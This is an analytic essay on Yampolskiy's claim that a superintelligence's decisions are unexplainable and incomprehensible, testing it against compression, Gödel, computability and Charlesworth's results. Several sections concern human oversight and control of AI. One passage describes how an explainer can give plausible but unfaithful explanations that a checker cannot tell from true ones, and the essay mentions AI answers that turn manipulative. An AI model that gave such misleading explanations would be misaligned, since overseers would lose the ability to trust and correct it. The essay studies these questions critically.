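# The argument that superintelligent decisions cannot be explained to humans

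## What the argument claims

Some AI safety researchers argue that people will never fully understand the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They hold that any explanation of such a decision must either leave out something that mattered or be more than a person can grasp. If they are right, people who oversee a superintelligence will do so without fully understanding its decisions.

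The worry grew as engineers moved from writing rules to training neural networks. For decades they wrote the rules of human experts into their programs, often as decision trees, and a person could follow a program's reasoning by following the branches. A deep neural network instead learns from data a huge set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each piece of input affects the output. An engineer can inspect every weight and still have no idea why the network gave one answer rather than another. The field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining a network's answers. The argument here is about whether any method could do this once the system is far more intelligent than its audience.

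The idea predates today's AI systems. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) predicted that people would understand a superintelligent machine's mind about as well as pets understand their owners'. He wanted designers to give the machine no interests of its own, because people could never resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs. In 2017, David Weinberger argued in *Wired* that machine learning already gave people knowledge whose justification no human could follow. He thought this was different in kind from a lay person's inability to follow a string theorist, because the machine's justification is nothing like a human one.

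Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quoted both writers and turned the worry into a claim of impossibility. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the definitions and most of the reasoning. He later gave the subject a chapter in his book *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), which also has chapters on whether people can predict, verify and control advanced AI.

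### Two definitions and a mortgage application

Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" to mean that, for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

Both definitions cover only "certain decisions". Yampolskiy grants that people can fully explain and understand a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he places AI systems on a spectrum from that program to completely opaque systems. His argument is about a superintelligence working in new and unrestricted domains. But the definitions require explanations to be 100% accurate and understanding to be complete.

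Read strictly, unexplainability and incomprehensibility are nearly the same claim. If no human can completely understand any accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible, and the reverse also follows. The difference is that unexplainability is the AI's inability to produce an explanation suited to people, while incomprehensibility is people's inability to understand the explanation it does produce.

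Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications based on a hundred features of the applicant. A full explanation would list every feature and all the network's weights, which would be useless to the applicant. A simpler explanation would list only the one or two features that counted most. But the other features also contributed, and a network that used only the top two might have produced a different decision.

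The short version can be badly wrong. Suppose each feature adds points to a score or subtracts them, and the bank refuses anyone who ends below zero. Income adds 3 points and length of employment adds 2. Each of the other 98 features subtracts 0.06, or 5.88 in all. The total is −0.88, so the bank refuses the applicant even though the two weightiest features are both favourable. The problem is worse in a real network, where features also interact and have no fixed number of points each.

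### The argument step by step

Yampolskiy does not number his premises. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. An explanation is useful to people only if it is simpler than the process it explains.
2. For some decisions of a superintelligence, every account simple enough for people leaves out something relevant to the decision.
3. The full account of those decisions exceeds what any human can grasp.
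4. People can oversee a decision only if they understand it.
5. So people cannot oversee those decisions.

Premise 1 rules out presenting the raw weights as an explanation. Premise 2 is that a short explanation omits something that mattered, and premise 3 is that people cannot understand a complete one. Together, premises 2 and 3 form a dilemma.

Much of the dispute over premise 2 is about what counts as "relevant". Yampolskiy writes that an explanation should be simpler than the whole model yet keep all the information relevant to the decision, and he argues from the mathematics of data compression that some decisions do not allow both. But what is relevant may depend on who is asking. An applicant might want to know whether her debts were the reason she was rejected. The bank can run the network again with the debts halved, and if the answer changes, it can tell her that she would have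 been approved with half the debt. This explanation is short and true, though it omits nearly everything about the network. It is lossy, meaning that it leaves out some of the information that went into the decision, and Yampolskiy's standard of accuracy counts that omission as an error. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), which formally treats a related dilemma, concludes instead that explanations should cover only those parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application.

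Another way around premise 2 is to let the AI make only decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy advises against this because the system would then pass over the best decision, which might reduce safety. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which asks whether citizens could judge the authority of a superintelligent ruler, adds that an agent whose advantage comes from thinking in ways humans cannot would lose that advantage if it had to reason in human terms. Both points seem right, but they describe disadvantages that a society could choose to accept, so this part of the argument does not establish an impossibility.

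For premise 3, Yampolskiy relies mainly on limits of human intelligence and memory. *Cognitive Comparability* distinguishes between reasoning that is merely hidden from people and reasoning they could not follow even with full access. Disclosure solves only the first problem, and premise 3 depends on the second. A milder form of the second problem already exists. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), developers who want to help people understand a complex system often give them so much explanatory information that they may be unable to process it all, and those people's control of the system suffers. This is evidence about overloaded users, and it provides little insight into what the best-equipped team of specialists could understand in ten years.

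Premise 4 links explanation to safety. Yampolskiy defended it in a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Lucas Perry, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*. He said that meaningful control requires understanding what is happening, why, and what is likely to happen next. Perry objected that parents give children simplified accounts all the time, and that the lost detail does no harm when the parents care about the child. Yampolskiy agreed, but replied that the child is not in control.

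The reply depends on what counts as control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds by what a self-driving car does when its passenger wants it to stop. Under explicit control, it brakes at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can stop safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do the passenger good. In that last case, Yampolskiy says, the AI is in control. So for him, people who understand none of the AI's reasons have lost control, even if it treats them well. Perry asked instead whether things would turn out well, and premise 4 leaves that open.

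Some oversight is possible without understanding the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that it is useful to know that we cannot understand an advanced AI. A regulator who learns that nobody understands a system can refuse to let it run. This kind of oversight is crude, and it works only while people still have the power to refuse.

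In the interview, Yampolskiy also conceded that the loss comes in degrees. Between two nearly equal minds, an explanation that leaves out the last variable may do no harm, and the unexplained share grows with the gap in intelligence. This is more plausible than the absolute definitions, but it changes the argument. If some loss is harmless, someone has to show that a superintelligence's explanations would lose the part that matters for safety. Yampolskiy answers that a system making a billion decisions a minute will fail on its first day even if failures are rare, and that humanity could lose everything from a single failure.

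### What people might want explained

The mortgage applicant wants an explanation of a single decision. A regulator might instead want an account of how the network treats applicants in general. *Talking Back* (2025) calls these local and global explanations and notes that human explanations are mostly local. An employer might say that one candidate got the job for a PhD and a strong publication record, and later that another got it for industrial experience and large grants. Each explanation may be true of its own case without describing how the employer decides in general.

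People might also want to know a system's aims, and for this the details of its decisions matter less. Someone who watches a chess program knows that it is playing to win, even without an explanation of any one move or a theory of how it plays. For safety, the aims may be what people most need to know, and they were Hibbard's concern too.

Yampolskiy's reasoning applies most directly to single decisions. Even if it is right about those, people might still be able to establish that a system never uses an applicant's religion, for example, or that it is not trying to deceive them. A system might also explain each step truthfully without anyone understanding its overall aims. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), on language models that offer explanations of decisions, makes the related argument that evaluators should specify what an explanation is about before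 judging it. Otherwise, a rationale that mentions several possible causes can be credited for whichever one later fits the data.

### Four achievements that are easy to confuse

In Yampolskiy's second example, a superintelligent chess program sacrifices its queen and explains the sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. He writes that an explanation, in its ideal form, is a proof that the decision is correct.

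It is odd to call the proof an explanation of the decision, because it shows that the move is good but not how the program came to choose it. A player could find the same mate by luck. A *faithful account* would match how the program actually reached its choice, including which positions it searched, what value it gave them, and what made it drop the alternatives. In the mortgage case, the full list of weights is faithful in this sense but useless to the applicant.

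A *grasped account* is one that a person has understood. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) quotes the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who holds that understanding a phenomenon means having a working model of it in one's mind. A chess player who grasps the sacrifice can say what would change if a pawn stood one square further on. People can also grasp an unfaithful account, as the applicant does when told about two features out of a hundred. Whether an account works as an explanation therefore depends on the listener, unlike its faithfulness.

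People know that a *verified answer* is correct, whether or not they see why. In chess, they can check every line of play to checkmate, or have a computer do it, and still have no idea how anyone would think of the move. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), on the possibility that AI systems form concepts with no human counterpart, asks how people should act if reliable control and verification arrive before full understanding.

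Last, people may have only a *trusted source*. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine chooses one move over another. They trust the move without having checked it because the engine has a record of winning.

Together, premises 2 and 3 deny that people can have a complete and faithful explanation that they also understand. They don't rule out verifying an answer or trusting its source. Yampolskiy argues against verification separately, but he treats an explanation as a proof, which confuses explaining a decision with verifying it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven. It acknowledges that both rest on equating explanation with proof, and that the original paper never settled what accuracy is measured against.

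### A separate claim about prediction

Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as a separate claim. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines it as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently what specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals. Its proof is that if a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

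A decision can be unpredictable without being unexplainable, and the reverse is also possible. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win. Yet a player can follow a queen sacrifice that nobody foresaw once it has led to checkmate. A mortgage broker may learn from a few thousand cases to guess the network's answers very well without ever finding out how it weighs anything. Unpredictability also allows for good but imperfect predictions. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability would be enough, and Perry's objection raises a similar question about explanation.

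### Consequences for safety

Yampolskiy draws two practical consequences, one of which concerns accidents. When an AI causes an accident, engineers need an accurate explanation to find the cause and prevent the next one, and they cannot get it from a black box. This is hard to dispute for systems that give no account at all, but the argument is weaker for systems that give lossy accounts. Investigators can find the cracked bolt that brought down an aircraft without describing the whole aircraft, and a partial account of a network might isolate a fault in the same way if it covers the part that contains the fault.

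The other consequence is that people who grow used to accepting answers without explanations will treat the AI as an oracle, and will not be able to tell if it begins to give wrong or manipulative answers. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes the beginnings of this in institutions that take a model's advice on military logistics, financial risk or critical infrastructure, where the model is right often enough to become indispensable but people cannot fully examine its reasoning. The danger is greatest where the answer itself is hard to check. Playing out the moves exposes a false claim of checkmate in twelve moves, but there is no such test for advice on a thirty-year economic policy.

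Explanations may not protect people from manipulation either. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe three roles. One party makes a decision, another explains it, and a third uses the explanation to check the decision and can veto it. The only perfectly correct explanation is the entire computation, which the checker cannot follow, so the explainer has to simplify and can choose among many simpler accounts that fit the same decision. A bank that refused an applicant for a forbidden reason could point to a short credit history, if that fits the refusal too. Such an explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing whether or not it is faithful, and the checker could not tell it from a true one without further assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof of this. They also suggest, without proof, that the wider the gap in complexity between the real process and the explanation, the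 more harmful decisions someone can plausibly justify.

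## Proofs from compression, logic and computability

Yampolskiy presents unexplainability and incomprehensibility as impossibility results and supports them with theorems from data compression, mathematical logic and the theory of computation. The theorems are sound, but the step from each one to an AI's decisions is doubtful because none of them is about explanations.

### Compression

The main argument for unexplainability treats an explanation as a compressed file. One can write any decision, together with the data and the model that produced it, as a string of ones and zeros. Yampolskiy equates explaining the decision with lossless compression of that string, which lets a computer restore the original exactly. Some strings cannot be compressed this way. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string. If all eight had shorter descriptions,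 at least two would share one, and nobody could tell which string that description stood for.

The same count shows how rare compressible strings are. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits. A description that saves at least 10 bits has at most N − 10 bits, and there are only 2ᴺ⁻⁹ − 1 strings that short. So fewer than one string in 2⁹, or 512, can be shortened by 10 bits or more. For 100 bits, the share is below one in 2⁹⁹. A better compression method cannot change this, because the limit depends only on how many short descriptions there are.

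This proves that most strings are incompressible, but not that an AI's decisions are among them. Novels and computer programs are a tiny minority of all possible files, and they compress well.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies the count to whole decision rules. Suppose a bank asks each applicant twenty yes-or-no questions. A rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them have a description of 1,000 bits or less, so almost none has a short description. But almost all of them are also useless to a bank. Under such a rule, the decisions for two applicants who differ in a single answer are unrelated. Nobody could learn the rule from examples, because knowing the correct decisions for half a million applicants would not help predict the next one.

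A network that learns from examples succeeds only on problems that have regularities. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár drew this conclusion in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010) from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. They reasoned that if one kind of intelligence helps with many tasks, those tasks must share regularities. Li similarly argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) that no learning algorithm could exist in a world of incompressible noise. A successful AI is therefore unlikely to be incompressible in the way a random string is.

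Part of what a model learns may still be incompressible. Salamon and colleagues mention the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half would produce the numbers in the second. A large language model stores many such facts, and a complete account of the model would have to list them. This gives Yampolskiy some support if the whole model has to be explained, but a single decision may draw on only a few of those facts.

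The standard measure of how far a network can be compressed is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No program can calculate it in general. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes, Gregory Chaitin also proved that for every formal system there is some number such that the system cannot prove any string's complexity is greater. Suppose mathematicians could prove that certain strings need a billion bits. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first proof of this kind, and print the string it was about. That program might be only a few thousand bytes long, so the string would not need a billion bits after all. So nobody can prove from the usual axioms of mathematics that a very large network is incompressible, although a single short description would be enough to prove that it is compressible.

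Such a description exists for AlphaZero, a system DeepMind introduced in 2017 that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network has tens of millions of weights. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the weights are determined by the rules of chess, the training program and the random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generators). This description is much shorter than the list of weights and loses nothing, because anyone with enough computing power could run the program and get the same network. By the standard of lossless compression, it is an excellent explanation, but it is useless to a player who wants to know why AlphaZero gave up a bishop. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) makes the general point that people who write a machine-learning program do not thereby understand what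 it learns, and often write it because they don't know how the task is done.

The description is short because it leaves the reader to play out the millions of games needed to get from the rules to the weights. Salamon and colleagues discuss a theorem by Manuel Blum and a related idea of Stephen Wolfram's, computational irreducibility, which suggest that some processes cannot be predicted faster than by running them. This would support Yampolskiy's worry better than the counting argument does, because it concerns the effort of getting from a description to an answer. But it too covers only some processes, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence's decisions must be among them.

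Decisions can also be easy to explain even when the record of them has no short description. If a bank decided on each applicant by tossing a coin, the record of ten thousand decisions would almost certainly be incompressible, yet "the coin landed tails" would completely explain each refusal. Yampolskiy's own paper quotes Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who warned in 1998 that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

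*The Limits of AI Explainability* also proves a theorem about explanations that take the form of a simpler model. If the simpler model's complexity is lower than the AI's by more than a fixed amount, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise the simpler model would compute exactly what the AI computes, so the AI's complexity would also be low. The theorem gives a precise version of the claim that short explanations leave something out, for explanations of a whole system. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* proves a related quantitative result. But the disagreement may have little practical importance, since the simpler model might differ from the bank's network only for an applicant who is 140 years old.

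In earlier work, Yampolskiy also applied counting to minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and other minds could have far more, so he concluded that humans could never fully understand those minds. This doesn't follow, because people don't need a separate brain state for every state of the thing they understand. For example, a mechanical counter with a billion billion digits has far more possible states than a brain whose 100 trillion synapses each store a few bits, but anyone who can add one understands the counter.

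### Choosing only explainable decisions

Yampolskiy warns that an AI which made only explainable decisions would miss the best ones. He is partly right, because limiting the AI's options can never improve the best one available. But the limit makes the best available option worse only if every one of the best options is unexplainable, and the counting argument gives no reason to expect that. Most strings are incompressible, but it doesn't follow that most good decisions are.

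Requiring an AI to be understandable could make it less capable if its strength comes from processes whose results can't be worked out without running every step. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) reports Wolfram's argument that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from those processes.

Even then, the explainable decision might be safer. Suppose the best plan is worth 100, the best explainable plan is worth 97, and there is a 5% chance that the AI has a fault that makes its plan worthless. Suppose also that reviewers who understand a plan always notice the fault and switch to their own plan, which is worth 80. Explainable plans are then worth 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 80 = 96.15 on average, and unexplained plans are worth 95. If the chance of a fault is 1%, unexplained plans are worth more, at 99 compared with 96.83.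 In this example, Yampolskiy's advice to discourage explainable-only decisions is right only if the AI is reliable enough. By his own account, people who accept answers without explanations cannot tell whether it is.

### Unprovable truths

Yampolskiy's argument from logic uses Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, whose axioms and rules of inference are so exact that a computer can check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor disproved. Either that statement or its negation is true, so at least one arithmetical truth has no proof in the system.

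Yampolskiy maps each AI decision to a conjecture about the natural numbers and each explanation to a proof. Explaining why a conjecture is true means proving it. Some true conjectures have no proof, so he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

A mapping can carry a result from one subject to another only if it preserves the property in question. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) gives a valid example. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. One can write a program that generates every such map in turn, tries every colouring, and stops if it finds a map that needs more than four colours. The theorem is true if and only if the program never stops, so a proof of either fact is a proof of the other. Yampolskiy provides no such link. He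 says that his mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decision and is just a useful tool for showing impossibility in some cases. Without the link, one could pair the bank's refusal with any conjecture, and the lack of a proof would have no bearing on the refusal.

Gödel's theorem is also a poor fit for decisions that an AI has already made, because each one is the result of a finite calculation. Basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of the form "this program, given this input, stops with this output", and the step-by-step record of the calculation is in effect the proof. The true statements that it cannot prove are about infinitely many cases, for example that a certain program never stops. So every decision that a computer has reached has a complete and faithful account. That account may be much too long to read, but this problem does not come from the theorem.

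A decision might still depend on an unprovable truth. Suppose an AI must judge whether a piece of software is safe, and the software is safe only if a certain search never ends. The AI correctly judges that the search never ends, although no proof of this exists in standard mathematics. It might have reached this judgement by testing ten billion cases without finding an exception, or by adopting an extra axiom. People could follow either explanation. Neither the superintelligence nor the people overseeing it could have a proof from the standard axioms, so the theorem limits both equally.

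Gödel's theorem also does not describe people. In the kind of system Gödel studied, a single contradiction makes it possible to prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Charlesworth points out that human reasoners are inconsistent but do not end up accepting every statement, and that even Gödel, Turing and Einstein made mathematical errors in their research. Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* introduced many readers to the theorem, said that applying it to the question of whether minds can understand themselves is a metaphor.

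### Weaker and stronger machines

Yampolskiy argues for incomprehensibility by analogy with automata theory, which ranks idealised machines by their memory. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether the brackets match in expressions of unlimited length, because it would eventually run out of states for counting the open ones. A machine that can also pile symbols on a stack can match brackets but fails on some more complicated patterns. The Turing machine ranks highest because it has an unlimited tape to write on. Yampolskiy suggests that people will fail to comprehend some explanations from a superintelligence, just as a finite automaton fails to recognise some patterns that a Turing machine can.

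He qualifies the analogy by noting that a superintelligence would not have infinite memory, and that people would be in the same class of machine if they had infinite time. But he argues that a machine able to hold a trillion items in short-term memory would seem infinite to people, who can hold about seven.

The theorems no longer apply after that concession, because they separate machines on inputs of unlimited length. A finite automaton with about a thousand states can check brackets nested up to a thousand deep. People are also not limited to seven items, because they can write things down. Turing modelled his 1936 machine on a person calculating on squared paper, so a person with enough paper and patience can do anything a Turing machine can.

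The remaining difference is in speed and capacity, and it is enormous. A large language model performs on the order of 10¹⁵ calculation steps to write a page, and someone who checked one step every second would need more than 30 million years to check them all. But people rarely understand anything by retracing every step. The ranking also concerns machines that work alone, whereas someone who receives an explanation has help. For example, a person who could never find the prime factors of a very large number can check them by multiplying them together once a computer has found them.

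Yampolskiy also predicts that nobody could understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested so high. IQ can't support this argument because it ranks people against one another. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so only about one person in 10²³ would score 250 or higher, which is at least ten standard deviations above average. A score of 250 therefore doesn't correspond to any ability anyone has measured.

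### What Charlesworth proved

Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, proved a more relevant theorem, which Yampolskiy cites in support of incomprehensibility. It concerns halting problems, where the task is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

The Comprehensibility Theorem is about an agent (a person, an AI, or a group of people with their computers) and software that outputs answers to halting problems. If the agent can correctly deduce correctness properties of the software, it can also correctly deduce that the software lacks the agent's own ability to solve halting problems.

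The condition is very demanding, because the agent must be able to prove, for every program, whether the software's verdict on it is wrong. An agent who can do this can also build a new program that runs the software on the new program itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, running for ever if the verdict is "it stops" and stopping if the verdict is "it runs for ever". The software's verdict is then wrong, and the agent can prove it and give the right answer. If the software never reaches a verdict, the new program runs for ever, and the agent can prove that too. In every case, the agent solves a halting problem that the software does not.

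Unlike Gödel's theorem, this one does not require a consistent reasoner. It holds even if the software is wrong about 99% of programs and the agent makes any number of mistakes about other matters.

Charlesworth extends the argument to self-understanding by letting the software be an exact simulation of the agent. The simulation then has all of the agent's capabilities, so the agent cannot correctly deduce that the simulation lacks one. The agent therefore cannot deduce the correctness properties either. To turn this into a limit on understanding, Charlesworth needs the extra assumption that fully understanding something requires being able to make deductions about a program that simulates it. He bases it on a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth but takes no position on whether the assumption is true.

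Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself would not be able to explain itself. The theorem is much weaker than that. An agent can fail the condition because of one program, the trap, and still prove much else about itself. An explanation of why a bank refused a loan doesn't need to cover that program. People have the same limit, but they can still explain truthfully that they left early to catch a train.

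The theorem also bears more directly on human oversight. A superintelligence could presumably solve every halting problem that people can solve. If so, people could not meet Charlesworth's condition for it, meaning that there would be at least one program for which they could not prove whether the superintelligence's verdict was wrong. This proves that people cannot have one kind of complete knowledge about a machine at least as capable as they are. But a single exception among infinitely many programs is enough to make that knowledge incomplete. An argument that oversight would fail would also have to show that the exceptions include cases that matter for oversight.

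In his 2019 paper, Charlesworth dropped the requirement that the agent deduce anything correctly. According to the newer theorem, either no computer program can simulate an agent's responses, or there is a specific halting problem that the agent cannot answer correctly, which he calls a blind spot. The blind spot depends on how one asks the question, since the same agent might correctly answer "true" if given only the true statement to judge. The theorem also applies to any real-world entity, even one that never produces an output, such as Charlesworth's example of a rock, so this limit can't be what makes a superintelligence hard to understand.

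### The survey's verdict

In a later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and record whether each has a proof. They record proofs for Gödel's, Turing's, Chaitin's and Charlesworth's theorems, and note that Charlesworth's equates comprehension with producing proofs about halting games. They record no proof for Yampolskiy's own results, unexplainability and incomprehensibility, because both rest on treating an explanation as a proof.

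Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the 2019 paper defines understanding only vaguely, as something like checking a proof. It also assumes either that the AI is honest or that people have the full model. One of the limits it borrows, that some proofs are too long for anyone to survey, is on the list as unproven.

Results in Gödel's tradition rule out perfect guarantees of safety, but in their survey Brcic and Yampolskiy expect the limits to be much less strict if people accept some uncertainty. None of the theorems discussed here rules out an explanation that is wrong in one case out of a thousand.

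Brcic and Yampolskiy also sketch a new proof that no agent can be aware of all its own processes. They define awareness of a process as observing it and predicting it with a model, which is itself a process that uses resources. A process that was aware of itself would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on forever, which a finite machine can't do. So every agent has some process it isn't aware of. But that process could be the one that produces the awareness, and the agent might still be aware of the process that made a particular decision, such as refusing a mortgage.

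### Two arguments from 2026

Cheng offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot fully explain a language model. If they could, there would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, an older kind of program that engineers wrote from specialists' rules. But expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of a language model are precisely the ones that rules cannot capture.

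The history of expert systems shows only that the rules people managed to get from specialists were too weak, not that every possible set of rules is. Yampolskiy notes that one could in principle convert any AI, including a neural network, into a huge decision tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. That tree would count as an expert system in Cheng's argument, and it would do everything the network does. Cheng comes close to granting this, writing that a thick enough manual could in theory list every branch, though not in practice. That concession removes the contradiction and leaves the familiar point that the full set of rules would be too long.

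Cheng's second argument that rules must fail starts from Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. Ding's best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the width of the gap between the bones and the force he has just used, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng holds that such knowledge is impossible to write down, because the variables are continuous and all affect one another, while language and logic are discrete. The planets are a counterexample. They all pull on one another continuously, yet Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, even though working out its consequences may take a computer. Also, language models run on digital hardware, so their calculations are already discrete.

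Even if no set of rules could capture a whole model, the rules might miss only trivial quirks of phrasing and still explain what makes the model valuable. Cheng does not reject partial explanations and values interpretability research, the study of a network's internal workings, because it can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

Li argues from Landauer's principle in physics, which sets a minimum for the heat that a computer gives off when it erases one bit of information. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so Li reasons that the complexity of any single step in a person's thinking is limited. Anything more complex lies beyond that person's "Intelligence Horizon". People could then check that a superintelligence's strategy had worked but would never know why, which Li calls "Check-but-never-Know".

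Li's formula gives an extremely high limit. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts would be enough for almost 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so this limit would allow a brain to take in the whole network hundreds of millions of times per second. People can't do this because of how brains work, not because of the heat they give off.

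Li states the limit as a postulate, and it doubles when a person thinks for twice as long. Li's framework also allows a mind to reach a distant conclusion through a chain of small steps, though Li says no such chain exists for an irreducible strategy. But every computation is already a chain of very small steps, so the difficulty is again the length of the chain.

Li's main example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first dismissed the move as a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. This suggests that some understanding can arrive late, which is evidence against a fixed horizon. Li also holds that abstract principles need few enough resources for minds at every level to share them. If so, a superintelligence could convey the general idea behind a plan to people, who would miss only the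 detail.

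## A theorem on short and faithful explanations

The counting argument shows that most strings have no short description, but it gives no reason to think an AI's behaviour is among them. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, published in May 2026, Atsushi Suzuki of the University of Hong Kong and Jing Wang of the University of Greenwich argue from the AI's success instead. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret an explanation of the AI, and that explanation is completely faithful.

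The idea is that an AI that answers hard questions well must contain whatever the questions leave out. A completely faithful explanation has to contain the same material. If there is a lot of it, the explanation will be too long for anyone to take in.

### Perplexity, complexity and length

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity. If Q(y|x) is the probability that a language model gives output y to input x, the perplexity of y is 1/Q(y|x). If a model gives the correct answer one time in eight, the perplexity of that answer is 8, and its log perplexity, in base 2, is 3 bits. A model that always gives the correct answer has a log perplexity of 0, so lower is better. Researchers often average perplexity over the words of a text, but here it applies to the whole output.

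The theorem measures the complexity of the environment by conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y when given the input x. This counts only the information in the answer that isn't already in the question. For example, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* calculates that a table of all products up to 100 × 100 takes about 70,000 bits to store. But a short multiplication program can work out any entry from the two numbers, so each answer has low complexity given its question. A stranger's phone number can't be worked out from their name, so the program has to contain the number itself.

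Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can read it and calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes. A label such as "Network 7" doesn't qualify, even if it identifies a network uniquely, because nobody could calculate anything from it. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and do not try to define interpretability. That assumption is enough for an impossibility proof.

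The theorem is that the expected log perplexity plus the length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the expected conditional Kolmogorov complexity, up to a logarithmic term and a constant. In symbols:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here E is the average over questions and their correct answers, and e is the explanation of how the AI responds to a question. The length of e is |e| in characters and L|e| in bits, where L is the largest number of bits needed for any character. The constant c is the same for every AI and every question.

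The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate how probable each output is. A standard coding method then gives more probable outputs shorter codewords, with about −log Q(y|x) bits for y. The explanation and the codeword are together enough to reproduce y from the question, so they form a program for y, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

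### What the bound forces

Suppose the only correct answer to a question has a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the AI gives it half the time, so the log perplexity is 1 bit. Leaving the constant aside, a completely faithful explanation then needs at least about 9,970 bits, or about 1,400 characters of plain English text. A shorter explanation requires a higher log perplexity. If the explanation were 20 bits (about three characters) shorter than this minimum, the AI could give the correct answer at most about once in two million attempts.

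The result changes when outputs are partly random, because the perplexity term already includes the randomness. The table compares four cases, each with an AI that predicts as well as possible. All figures are in bits and leave out the constant.

| Correct output | Complexity | Log perplexity | Minimum length of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer | 10,000 | 0 | about 9,970 |
| 4,000 fixed bits and 6,000 random ones | 10,000 | 6,000 | about 3,980 |
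| 10,000 coin tosses | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Yes or no | about 1 | 0 | about 0 |

Nobody can predict coin tosses, so even the best AI gives each sequence of 10,000 tosses a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The perplexity term alone then satisfies the inequality, and "it tosses a fair coin 10,000 times" is a complete and faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang make the general point that randomness alone does not force an explanation to be long. Explanations have to be long when they involve fixed material that nobody can derive from the question.

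The last row matters most for Yampolskiy's mortgage example. A program can store the answer "refuse" in a single bit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a very short explanation of any yes-or-no decision. More generally, a program can always contain the answer, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length, and the bound for a single question never forces an explanation much longer than the answer. If an AI writes a one-page plan, the theorem doesn't rule out a one-page explanation. That explanation might not be any good, though, because a faithful account in this sense gives only the probabilities of outputs and need not give any reasons.

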